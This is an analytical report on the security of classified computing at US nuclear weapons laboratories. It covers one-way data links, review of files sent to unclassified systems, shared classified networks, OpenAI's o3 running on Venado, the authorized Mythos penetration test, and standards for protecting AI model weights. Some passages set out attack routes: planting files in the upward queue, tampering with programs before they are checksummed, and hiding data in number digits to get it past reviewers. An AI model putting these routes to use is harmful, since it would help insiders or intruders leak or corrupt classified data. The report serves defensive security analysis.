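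Downward transfers at Livermore were once easier for some users. The laboratory had separate review categories for certain subjects and administrative files, and it issued permits that lightened the review of some files. By June 2000, about a year after Richardson suspended classified computing, Livermore used only two categories. People with an approved need could submit files for review, and everyone else could send nothing down. Each part of the laboratory could resume downward transfers only after it had rebuilt its pool of reviewers and revised its policy, so Livermore had presumably halted most transfers until then.

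### How the one-way link works

The link arrived some time after the 2006 manual, which mentions only tape. In an undated bulletin, Livermore Computing announced that the link, which some users already had, had become the default for upward transfers on "Tuesday, February 11". February 11 fell on a Tuesday in 2014, 2020 and 2025. The bulletin's login instructions for Restricted Zone users call for a type of token that Livermore has since replaced, so 2014 or 2020 is more likely. According to Livermore Computing, the lab also extended the link to iSNSI, a second classified network, but tape remained the only way to move files down from it.

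Livermore's manual does not describe the link's hardware, but the principle is simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a one-way link built from parts costing about $70. Some commercial ones cost more than $100,000. Ordinary fiber-optic equipment has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. Story and den Besten ran a fiber from the sender's transmitter to the other side's receiver, left the other side's transmitter unconnected, and covered it with electrical tape. The sender's equipment would not work without an incoming signal, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back to it.

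An attacker who takes over the receiving computer still cannot send anything back, because no fiber runs in that direction. A firewall offers a weaker guarantee, since an attacker who exploits a flaw in its software may be able to change its rules.

The receiving computer also cannot acknowledge data over a one-way link. Computers divide a file into small pieces called packets, and on a normal connection the receiver can request any that are missing. Without those requests, the sender cannot detect that a packet was lost.

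Even a very low rate of packet loss matters for a large file. Suppose a 10 GB file consists of n = 7 million packets, and the link loses each packet independently with probability p. The chance that the whole file arrives is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 50 percent if p is one in ten million. If every packet were sent twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet would be p², so the file would almost certainly arrive.

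In their tests, Story and den Besten found that packets often disappeared in clusters, so two copies sent close together might both be lost. Almost all the losses happened because the receiving program processed packets too slowly. Slowing down the sender sometimes made transfers less reliable, but giving the receiving program a separate thread for writing out the data helped.

Story and den Besten also tested existing software. With netcat, a basic program that has no protection against packet loss, about 94 percent of transfers succeeded. Other programs send extra data from which the receiver can reconstruct missing packets, and two of these were reliable once the researchers had found the right settings. Their own program sends data more than once and detects failed transfers automatically. But the receiver still can't report a failure over the link, so a person has to notice it and send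 the file again.

Livermore sends no notice when a file has crossed the link, and Livermore Computing told users to phone its hotline if a file had not appeared within 15 minutes. The slower tape service, which still accepts upward transfers, does email the sender when a file arrives.

### One file going up

Suppose a weapon designer needs an unclassified table of material properties for a classified simulation. She must already have accounts on both the unclassified and classified sides. To use the transfer service, she also needs her computer coordinator's signature, and this approval does not expire.

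The transfer service accepts direct connections only from inside the laboratory, so a user working from home, even over a VPN, must first log in to a machine on site. Each unclassified zone has its own transfer server. A user with a Restricted Zone account must use the server in that zone and can't also have an account on the Collaboration Zone server.

She copies the table into a directory called TO. The service cannot process directories, so to send several files she would have to pack them into one archive. It also replaces spaces, hyphens and most other punctuation in file names with underscores, so a program that looks for the original name may fail to find it.

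Within five minutes the service puts her file in a queue. Batches of files cross the link in the order they joined the queue, and hers typically arrives 10 to 15 minutes after she submitted it. She then logs in to the transfer server on the classified side and collects the file from a directory called FROM. If she doesn't collect it, the service deletes it after several days.

The service can now handle much larger files than it could in 2006:

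| | 2006 manual | Undated bulletin | Current manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route up | Tape | One-way link | One-way link |
| Usual time | Under an hour | About 10 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Largest file | Just under 2 GB | 10 GB | No fixed limit |
| Capacity | 36 GB on each server | 20 GB per user at one time | 1 TB by link, 3 TB by tape |

The current manual recommends tape for upward transfers only for one-time moves of very large amounts of data. Such a transfer generally takes up to four hours. There is no fixed limit on file size, but the practical limits are disk space and the time needed to compute checksums, which show whether a file has changed in transit.

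### Malware on the way up

Livermore Computing makes users responsible for keeping "viruses, worms, trojan horses, and other hazards" out of files they move to a higher tier. The manual does not mention an automatic scan, though the laboratory may run one without describing it publicly. A designer can check a table of material properties for strange values, but she can do much less to check a compiled program from a software company, because she can't read its instructions and probably has no source code to compare it with.

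The ban on off-site connections also offers less protection than it seems to. Much of the Collaboration Zone is accessible from the internet, and its transfer server accepts connections from other machines in the zone, including connections authenticated with a stored key. An intruder who took over one of these machines and stole the key of a scientist with a transfer account could put a file in that scientist's TO directory, and the file would reach the classified tier about 15 minutes later.

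The attacker would still need somebody to open the file there, and the scientist might well be suspicious of a file she had not sent. He would do better to tamper with a program that she was about to send anyway. The link would deliver the altered program, and a checksum computed after the tampering would confirm only that the altered version had arrived intact. Livermore reduces this danger by making everyone with a Restricted Zone account use that zone's server, which is harder to reach from the internet.

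A malicious program that reached the classified tier could falsify results, as Taylor feared at Los Alamos. An intruder who could not send up more files could not give the program new instructions, and the program could leak secrets only by hiding them in a file that somebody later sent down or carried out. The security of the upward link therefore depends partly on the review of files sent down.

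### One file going down

Now suppose the designer has run her simulation and wants to use some unclassified results in a conference paper. Most users of the classified tier may not send anything down at all. For those who may, the process is as follows, according to the manual and the reviewers' guide from Livermore Computing:

1. She specifies the kinds of files she wants to move, and her division leader or department head approves the request. The approval lasts a year unless she renews it. It also assigns her to a pool of derivative classifiers who understand her work.
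2. She puts the results, as a text file, in the TO directory on the classified tape server. The file stays there until a reviewer acts.
3. She contacts a classifier from her pool, who moves the file to a review area that she cannot reach. This prevents her from replacing it with a different file after the review has begun.
4. The classifier copies the file to another classified machine and reads it in a text editor.
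5. A second classifier confirms the decision. The first can hand over the file or simply show it on his own screen.
6. If both consider the file unclassified, the first classifier marks it "pass".
7. Operators write the file to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified server. The designer can usually collect her file there one to two hours after the review.

The one to two hours do not include the review. A long file or a busy classifier could delay the transfer much more than the tape does.

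If the reviewers reject a file, the service deletes the copy held for transfer, overwrites its disk space and leaves the user a message. The user still has the original, and the classifier presumably has to delete the copy he made for reading. Both of these copies are on the classified tier, so rejecting a file does not cause a spill.

The service does not accept binary files for this review, which rules out compiled programs and AI model weights. Specially designated classifiers review pictures and films of simulations through a separate process, and users have to ask the hotline for details.

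Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), the form for requesting an account, states that authors must have their data reviewed separately before releasing it outside the laboratory. The conference paper would therefore need at least one more check after it passes.

### What a reviewer can miss

This process is much stricter than the one Wen Ho Lee exploited in 1993, because it requires a manager's approval and two reviewers. The ban on binary files would presumably also have blocked his archives, but it would not have blocked the source code inside them, because source code is ordinary text. To stop the code, a reviewer would have had to recognize it.

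Classified passages are harder to recognize in a long file. A simulation output of 50,000 lines fills 1,250 screens at 40 lines per screen, and most of those screens are covered with numbers. A reviewer who skimmed them could easily miss one classified value.

The software used to view a file can hide part of it. In 2001 Livermore introduced a viewer called MOLE because other common programs failed to show certain lines. If a line ended with a code that returned the cursor to the left margin without moving it down, the next line appeared on top of it. MOLE displayed these hidden lines and rang the terminal's bell at each one. It also counted unusual characters and refused to display files with too many of them. Under the current instructions, which don't mention MOLE, reviewers use a text editor. Many editors would also reveal the hidden lines.

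MOLE could not have found information hidden in the numbers in a file. If a results file contained a million 12-digit measurements, a malicious program could change the last digit of each one to encode something else, and the table would still look ordinary to the reviewer. A decimal digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so the file could hold more than 400 kilobytes of hidden data, enough for a fairly long computer program. Rounding the numbers before the transfer would destroy most of the hidden data, but the published instructions do not require it.

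A file moved in good faith can still contain classified information, because facts that are unclassified individually can be classified in combination. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) describes two ways this happens. In classification by association, combining facts in a specific way produces a classified statement. In classification by compilation, a large collection of similar facts becomes classified because its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

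Compilation is a particular problem for a system that reviews files as they arrive. If the designer sends down ten individually harmless tables over several months, different reviewers in her pool may approve them without anyone seeing all ten together. Even a reviewer who notices the pattern may lack the authority to decide whether the combined tables are classified. According to Sinkula, when no classification guide covers a compilation of nuclear weapons data, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides.

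A second reviewer should catch some of these mistakes. If each reviewer independently missed one classified passage in 20, both would miss only one in 400. But a second reviewer who looks at the first one's screen, after hearing that the file seems fine, is not very independent. Livermore could improve the second review by having the second classifier open the file separately, before learning what the first decided. Its instructions allow this but do not require it.

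The requirement for a second review has become stricter. From November 2000, departments could choose to require two reviewers. One part of the current guide still leaves that choice to departments, but another part requires a second classifier to confirm every review.

### Moving a whole machine

Sandia's Red Storm supercomputer, which entered service in 2005, had connections to the protected and classified tiers. Sandia could move most of its processors between the two tiers without moving the files.

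Sandia needed to switch a large part of one machine between unclassified and classified use because it had demand for both. Its programmers did almost all their work on simulation codes on the unclassified side, but many of the calculations that used those codes were classified. The weapons simulation program also had to give outside partners access to large unclassified machines. *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System* (Tomkins and Camp, 2003) describes switching as the only practical solution. The project cost about $90 million, so a second machine of the same size would have been expensive.

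John Noe, a manager at Sandia, recalled in DCD's *After the storm* that switching earlier computers between tiers had meant turning them off and disconnecting parts by hand, and that some components failed every time. Sandia experimented with built-in disconnect units on its next large machine, ASCI Red, and developed the idea further with the manufacturer Cray for Red Storm.

Red Storm's processors stood in rows of cabinets, with a classified section at one end and an unclassified section at the other. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006), each end had 2,688 processors and the middle section had 4,992. Sandia could connect the middle section to either end, which gave that side 7,680 processors, about three-quarters of the total. Switch cabinets between the sections mechanically disconnected the high-speed network that joined the processors. According to Sandia National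 Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2008), the machine had 20 of these cabinets by October 2008, and Sandia could also assign every processor to one side.

Each end of Red Storm had its own disks, login computers and management workstations. *Red Storm Infrastructure* describes separate clusters nearby that provided archives and graphics for the two sides. This separation was safer than the old Los Alamos network's shared file store, because a mislabeled file on Red Storm's classified disks had no path to the unclassified side.

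Sandia still had to make sure that the middle section did not carry classified data when it changed sides. Tomkins (2008) explained in *Red Storm* that the switchable parts had no persistent state that anyone could write from the classified side, so a classified program could leave data in their working memory but not in any storage that would survive a shutdown. Switching sides took about an hour, and the two ends could stay in production throughout.

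Data on disks lasts much longer, so Sandia handled disks differently. Manufacturers normally take back a failed disk under warranty, but Sandia had to destroy any that had held classified data. Tomkins and Camp included a special warranty for these disks in the requirements.

The rule that Tomkins described prevents a classified program from leaving data behind for unclassified users, but it does not necessarily protect the integrity of the classified side. If an intruder on the unclassified side had altered the permanent software in a switchable processor, the change might have still been there when the processor joined the classified side. Tomkins did not discuss whether other safeguards prevented this.

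In early 2008, Sandia devoted Red Storm for several weeks to planning the destruction of a disabled American spy satellite, which the Navy then shot down. The success encouraged Sandia to offer the machine to other national security agencies in a third, more restricted environment. *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) describes storage as the main obstacle, because Red Storm's built-in disks served only its two original networks. Sandia therefore connected a separate external storage cluster. In principle, several agencies could take turns connecting their own storage, and disconnecting it would remove their data from the machine.

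Dark Storm served one user, or one team working on the same project, at a time. Sandia accepted that this would waste some capacity. Noe and colleagues explained that protecting the information was worth more than keeping every processor busy.

They also tested the new storage system while it was still unclassified, which made it much easier to get help. Engineers in New Mexico sent records of each day's faults to specialists in Europe and received suggestions by the next morning. Sandia had planned a similar progression for one of Red Storm's supporting clusters. A presentation by Ballance, Red Storm's system manager, lists unclassified operation from fall 2004 and classified operation from June 2005.

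Moving a machine up once in this way is fairly easy, as Los Alamos later did with its supercomputer Venado. The laboratory can let outside engineers fix early problems before classified data arrives. Moving the machine back down is harder, because its disks will then contain secrets, and any other part that stores data may too. Red Storm could move back and forth only because its designers had kept permanent storage out of the section that moved.

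By 2010 Cray had installed nearly 80 systems based on Red Storm's design, but Sandia's was still the only one that could switch between classified and unclassified work, so few other customers seem to have needed that ability. Sandia shut Red Storm down in 2012, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm Case Study* (2019).

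## 2009 to 2026: shared classified networks, a classified cloud and commercial AI models

Red Storm's classified side was part of a network that extended far beyond Sandia. The classified tier is separate from the internet and from the laboratories' unclassified networks, but encrypted links connect it to classified systems at other laboratories, weapons plants and government offices. A commercial OpenAI model has run on it since 2025, and in June 2026 the NNSA announced a classified cloud service set up with Amazon.

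### Encrypted links between sites

In 1995 the Energy Department was in the final stages of approving SecureNet, a network that would let its sites share supercomputers and classified data. Cahoon, Noe and Vandevender (1995), in *High Performance Computing at Sandia National Labs*, explained that SecureNet used the department's ordinary research network, the Energy Sciences Network, with Motorola encryption units attached. Sandia particularly needed such links because it wanted to run large simulations across its sites in New Mexico and California.

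Suppose a designer in California sends a Secret file to a colleague in New Mexico. An encryption unit at the edge of her site's classified network scrambles the file with a secret key. The research network carries the scrambled data alongside unclassified traffic, and a unit in New Mexico with the matching key restores the file. Someone who taps the line between the two units can see that data is moving, and perhaps how much, but can't read it.

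Strictly speaking, this is weaker than an air gap, because a cable runs from the classified network, through the encryption unit, to a network that outsiders also use. An attacker who stole the keys or found a serious flaw in the unit might read the traffic or send their own. But an encryption unit does one narrow job, so experts can examine it much more thoroughly than a general-purpose computer. The alternative was to send tapes or disks by courier, and Los Alamos later had great trouble keeping track of its disks.

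In October 2025, Livermore's instructions for moving files between the three laboratories still referred to transfers "over SecureNet", but did not specify whether the traffic continued to cross the Energy Sciences Network.

### Using another laboratory's supercomputer

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells its classified users how to reach two Los Alamos machines, Tycho and Crossroads. A designer with a Los Alamos account does the following:

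1. She logs in to a machine in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility.
2. She checks that she has a valid Kerberos ticket, the same kind of temporary proof of identity that Livermore uses on its protected tier. If she doesn't, she authenticates again to get one.
3. She connects to a login computer for Tycho or Crossroads and gives her Los Alamos user name.
4. Los Alamos accepts the ticket and lets her in without a password.

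She can then use dedicated scripts to copy files between the two laboratories' classified machines, including their storage systems. The instructions do not call for a derivative classifier to review these files. This makes sense because both ends may hold Secret Restricted Data, but a file can therefore move from California to New Mexico with far less scrutiny than it would need to move to an unclassified computer at the same laboratory.

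The ticket is "forwardable", so she can also use it on the Los Alamos machine to open further connections. An intruder who took over that machine might also be able to open connections in her name, as with the direct logins to Rocinante.

### The Enterprise Secure Network

Weapons engineers, like supercomputer users, needed to share classified data. A part designed at Sandia may be made in Kansas City and installed in a warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas, so engineers at all three sites need the same drawings. The NNSA built the Enterprise Secure Network (ESN) for this kind of work. *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network* (Brown, 2011) reports that in March 2011 the network operated at the Secret Restricted Data level and supported 20 sites. The sites included the three laboratories, the main weapons plants, two other Energy Department laboratories, the White House science office and Britain's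 Atomic Weapons Establishment.

Each site had its own installation of standard equipment and commercial software. A common system checked users' identities and required two forms of proof for access across sites. The network's programs included tools for ordering spare parts and managing engineering data, along with a wiki and a phone book. People at one site could keep working if the links to the others failed. In January 2011 the average site was available 99.77 percent of the time, with less than two hours of interruption.

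The NNSA trusted some classified systems more than others, and it restricted access even for its British allies, who also design nuclear weapons. British users had ESN workstations but could not log in to American sites, and they could collect only files that a derivative classifier had reviewed. An air gap separated the ESN from British networks, so somebody had to carry the files across on portable media.

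A second gateway, then awaiting final approval, was to connect the ESN to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. It would carry email, files and web pages, and it had automatic virus checks, a content filter and tools to help people review classification. The filter mattered because both networks were approved for Secret information but not for the same category of it, so an email from the ESN to SIPRNet could cause a spill.

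Some nuclear data stays off the shared networks. When Vox's Joshua Keating visited the Los Alamos computing center in January 2026, he saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes containing data that the laboratory considered too sensitive for an accessible network. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing, told him that the library held "the world's nuclear information."

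### From office network to cloud

Many employees also read email and write documents on the classified tier. *Classified Concierge at Your Service* (Rogers, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes Sandia's classified network in 2011 as slow, short of money and at risk of hardware failures. In a customer survey the next year, a third of respondents gave its performance one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale. Sandia then added virtual desktops (which run on central servers), new shared storage, remote technical help and video calls. It planned to offer round-the-clock service and, eventually, mobile access.

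A poor classified network is a security problem because an engineer who has to wait several minutes for a drawing to open will be tempted to keep her own copy on a disk or discuss the details over unclassified email. The improvements at Sandia probably reduced that temptation, although Rogers and colleagues measured satisfaction and response times, not spills of classified information.

The NNSA later chose Sandia to design and run the NNSA Secret Cloud Network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering* describes it as one shared environment for email and collaboration, available to everyone connected to the classified network. Sandia was still working on the design when it announced the project.

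On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud to receive the agency's enterprise-wide authorization for such data. In a cloud, many users share a pool of servers, so the operator can give a project more computing power without buying a machine for it. The new cloud supports engineering, simulation and data analysis, and the agency wants it to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. It will also house the NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI.

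In its announcement, the NNSA promised shared tools "while maintaining boundaries", but it did not explain how the boundaries work. It did not say where the servers are, whether Amazon employees administer them, whether projects with different need-to-know run on the same physical machines, or how this cloud relates to the Secret Cloud Network at Sandia.

The risk depends heavily on these details. Everyone on the cloud presumably has the clearance for Secret Restricted Data, so a software error that exposed one project's files to another would be less serious than one in the 1970s file store, which could have delivered a Secret file to an uncleared user. But need-to-know restrictions would again depend on software settings. If company staff can change those settings, the NNSA also has to trust people who work for neither a laboratory nor the government.

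### How far a compromise could spread

Sharing saves money, since Livermore and Sandia can use Crossroads without buying their own. People also carry fewer disks and tapes between sites, and engineers are less likely to build a part from an outdated drawing. A central monitoring team can notice patterns that no single site would see, such as someone trying the same stolen password at five sites. The ESN already had central intrusion detection in 2011.

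On a shared network, a mistake at one site can affect every site. If each of n sites independently has a probability p of suffering a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2 percent and n at 20, that chance is about 33 percent. If an intruder at any site could reach everything on the network, even a laboratory with excellent security would face that 33 percent risk.

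The risk should be much lower than this because joining a network does not give a user access to every file on it. A Livermore designer needs an account at Los Alamos to read files there, and the machines should check her permissions. But GAO found in 2009 that users of the Los Alamos classified network had more access than their jobs required. On a shared network, that mistake may expose a laboratory's secrets to users at distant sites as well as its own.

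Central identity management has a similar drawback, because an intruder who took over the central system might be able to create an account that every site would accept. In 2011 the NNSA planned to keep the ESN's accounts and groups in one central directory and send read-only copies to the sites. This would reduce cost and complexity, and administrators could remove a dismissed employee's access everywhere at once. A good central record could also have prevented what happened in 1999, when Wen Ho Lee regained his account because the help desk did not know why he had lost it.

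The common software adds another risk, since a flaw in one product may affect every site that uses it. An attacker would still need a way in, such as a cleared accomplice or a Trojan horse in an upward transfer, but once inside he could reuse the same attack at other sites that use the product.

### How OpenAI's weights reached Venado

Venado is a Los Alamos supercomputer built for AI as well as simulation. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a general-purpose processor with one suited to AI, and 920 with general-purpose processors only. It opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on unclassified science. In that time, researchers used it to train a three-billion-parameter model that predicts how steel, shale, explosives and other materials crack.

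On January 30, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado. The machine would move to a classified network and serve researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Staff at the laboratories already used OpenAI models for hundreds of unclassified and other applications, but they couldn't enter Secret Restricted Data into a chatbot on the internet. To use the model on warhead data, the laboratory had to run it on a classified network.

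OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, then one of its most capable models, in person. They arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. Vox did not report how many briefcases there were, whether OpenAI had encrypted the contents, or who employed the guards.

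The precautions make sense if the main worry was theft of OpenAI's weights. Moving the weights onto a classified machine was an upward transfer, which disclosed no government secrets and needed no derivative classifier. But anyone who copied the weights on the way could have run a model that OpenAI had spent heavily to develop and had never released for download. Carrying the weights by hand kept them off the networks between the company and the laboratory, where a hacker might have intercepted them.

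Armed guards protect a file from theft in transit, but they can't show that nobody altered it before it went into the briefcase. A checksum could confirm that the laboratory had received exactly what OpenAI sent, but it could not detect a hidden fault from training. Reviewers can't find such a fault by reading the weights either, because the weights are a long list of numbers. Scientists who used the model's answers in weapons work would still need to check them, as they would with the output of any other new software.

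OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The clearances matter because an engineer without one could not look at a classified question that the model had answered badly. Even a cleared researcher presumably could not take a transcript of the exchange back to OpenAI's offices without a classification review.

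### When the machine moved

Vox and Los Alamos appear to disagree about when Venado joined the classified network. Vox wrote that Venado moved in August 2025, after an initial period of general scientific research. But on August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) stated that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made that same month.

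An earlier Los Alamos National Laboratory article, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (May 15, 2025), supports the laboratory's version. It described the work Venado would do "as it moves to a classified network". Mark Chadwick, who oversaw simulation and computation at the laboratory, already spoke of the move in the past tense in the same article, saying it "happened quickly".

The move was therefore under way by mid-May and complete by August 28. Vox may have used the date of the laboratory's announcement that o3 was running. Alternatively, the physical move may have happened in May and final approval for classified work may have come in August.

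No public account establishes whether Venado had already left the unclassified network when the briefcases arrived. If it had, the weights went straight from a locked case to the classified tier. Otherwise, they may have spent some weeks on a machine that outsiders could reach more easily, unless the laboratory waited to install them.

### The first year of use

Scientists at the three laboratories use the model like a chatbot from their desktop computers. They can type questions but cannot open the weight files. Grider told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". His comment suggests that the model was useful, but scientists can also come to depend on a tool whose mistakes they don't notice.

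In 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory marked one year of the partnership by announcing increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory now uses "super intelligence" for many kinds of AI work, so the phrase does not mean that the models surpass human scientists. Use was almost certain to grow in the first year of a new service, so the increase is weak evidence of how much the model has helped with weapons work.

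Vox described the results of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests as training data for AI. This could mean that the laboratory trains its own models on them, gives o3 excerpts along with a question, or retrains o3 itself. Retraining o3 would have the largest consequences for security, because the retrained model might be able to reproduce parts of the data. Its weights could therefore contain Restricted Data, and the laboratory would have to protect them for the government's sake as well as OpenAI's.

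Isolation also makes a model harder to update. OpenAI can replace a model on its public service without its customers doing anything, but a new version for Venado has to cross the boundary again. OpenAI released several generations of models between o3 and late 2026. The laboratory can choose when to upgrade and can test a new version before relying on it. But if deliveries are slow, its scientists may have better AI on their unclassified computers than on the machine that holds their most important data.

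### Mission and Vision

Vox reported that moving Venado cut off a number of unclassified scientific projects, which is one big reason Los Alamos plans two new supercomputers. Los Alamos will use Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science.

Sandia instead gave Red Storm a middle section that could switch between the classified and unclassified sides. Having two machines, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified work, costs more and can leave one idle while the other has a long queue. But each can stay on its own side for its whole working life, so nobody has to clear classified data out of Mission before an outside collaborator can use Vision. Cancer researchers also should not suddenly lose a computer because of a decision to do more AI work on weapons.

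The machines are behind the schedule Vox reported, under which both would arrive in the summer of 2026. On July 16, NNSA (2026) said it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Only the first server with the new Nvidia processor was due at Los Alamos that summer, for testing. The laboratory had said in August 2025 that it planned to deploy an AI machine for basic science in 2026, so Vox was probably repeating an official plan that was later delayed.

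Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both systems, and Nvidia will supply the chips. The NNSA expects the systems to run ordinary simulations and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. On a classified machine, an agent would need permission to open files and start programs. The laboratory would have to decide whether to give the agent all the permissions of the scientist who started it or only those the task requires. GAO's complaint about excessive access at Los Alamos concerned human users, but an agent with too much access could read files much faster than a person could.

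### Mythos and the classified systems

In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that Mythos, an Anthropic AI model, had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems. Anthropic had made the model available only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The company and US intelligence agencies had tested it together, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly.

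Finding a flaw can be as simple as noticing that a program doesn't check a password's length before storing it. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to write an input that makes the program do something useful to him, deliver it to a machine running the program, and get past any other defenses. Some flaws are easy to exploit once someone points them out, while others turn out to be harmless. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how many systems an attacker could take over.

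Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had described the test in much stronger terms at a hearing on June 11. He said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, which would mean it had exploited the flaws. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press.

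Some people online took Warner to mean that Mythos had attacked the government without permission. Shashank Joshi, an editor at The Economist who had quoted Warner, explained that the remark had been taken out of context. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the government had authorized the attack as a test to find weaknesses in its own networks.

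The official's account is safer to rely on, because the official distinguished between the two steps and Warner was repeating what he had heard in a private briefing. But the official is anonymous and gave few details, and the account does not rule out that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later.

Neither account mentions Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia or any other Energy Department site. Warner's phrase "almost all of our classified systems" could include them, but he did not list the systems, and the official mentioned only intelligence agencies as Anthropic's partners. There is no public evidence that anyone tested the laboratories' networks.

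The accounts also leave out where Mythos started. If the testers installed it inside a classified network or gave it copies of the software, the result would reveal weaknesses behind the air gap but would not show that an outsider could cross it. A break-in from outside would be far more alarming, but it seems less likely because a model on the internet has no connection to a truly isolated network.

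Even on the cautious reading, the test weakens the argument that flaws on an isolated network are tolerable because few insiders have the skill to exploit them. GAO worried in 2009 about "a knowledgeable insider" at Los Alamos, someone with both an account and the skill to exploit the network's weaknesses. An insider with a capable AI model would need much less skill. Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, according to The Next Web (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Mythos was good at such work but "not uniquely good", so an attacker might not need that model.

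The insider could use AI to find flaws without bringing a model into the building, because the ESN used commercial software, which anyone can study outside with any AI model. The insider could then carry in a short piece of code or memorize the steps. The laboratories can use the same models to find flaws first, but they have to transfer each repair up to the classified tier and install it at every site. In 2009 Los Alamos had not dealt effectively with known flaws on its classified network, so finding flaws faster will help only if the laboratories also repair them faster.

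## 2024 to 2026: would the laboratories' tiers protect AI model weights?

OpenAI's o3 runs on a classified network at Los Alamos, behind the same air gap as the laboratory's warhead data. An AI company could try to protect its own best models similarly, with an isolated network, one-way imports, reviewed exports and vetted staff. The company could store and train a model on such a network, and do most of its research there if it accepted delays. But it could not serve the model to the public from there, because a public service sends out far more text than anyone can review.

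### Five security levels

The research organization RAND interviewed about 30 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND counted one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked irretrievably. Most discussion of how to protect weights uses the report's scale, which defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure for the weights |
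|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limit all outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network |

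Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL4, the company keeps the weights in physically separate setups, and every connection to the outside passes through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. Cables with limited bandwidth could cap the data sent out each year, at 5 percent of the size of the weights in RAND's example. The company also needs four independent layers of defense, each meant to hold if all the others fail.

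SL5 requires eight layers of security and lets a company keep its weights in either of two places. The first is an isolated network, where several people must approve anything that leaves and no more than 50 GB a month may leave in any form, including disks and paper. The second is tamperproof hardware that runs the model and returns its responses but cannot output the weights. RAND expected companies to use the network for training and the hardware for public services, but knew of no such hardware.

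SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. This is a higher standard than the classified network GAO audited at Los Alamos in 2009 had to meet, because that network held nothing above Secret Restricted Data. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

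RAND's experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and cheap and others called ineffective and badly disruptive to legitimate work. The levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has tested a complete SL5 system against a real intelligence agency.

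### The draft standard and the companies

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, published a first draft of requirements for SL5, the highest level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

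*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes an air-gapped company network, which may cover several sites if encrypted links join them. Inside that network, further isolated areas called weight enclaves hold the most sensitive models and the few systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the company's network.

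This arrangement resembles the laboratories' classified tier but adds a boundary inside the air-gapped network. A hacker who got onto that network would still have to get the weights out of the enclave through a very slow connection.

AI companies had begun to build parts of this by 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and regarded the data limits as a step toward that.

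Anthropic did not design these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target the company. Its safety levels use a different scale from RAND's, so its "Level 3" does not mean SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, but acknowledged that no public information confirmed this.

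### How long it takes to copy a trillion parameters

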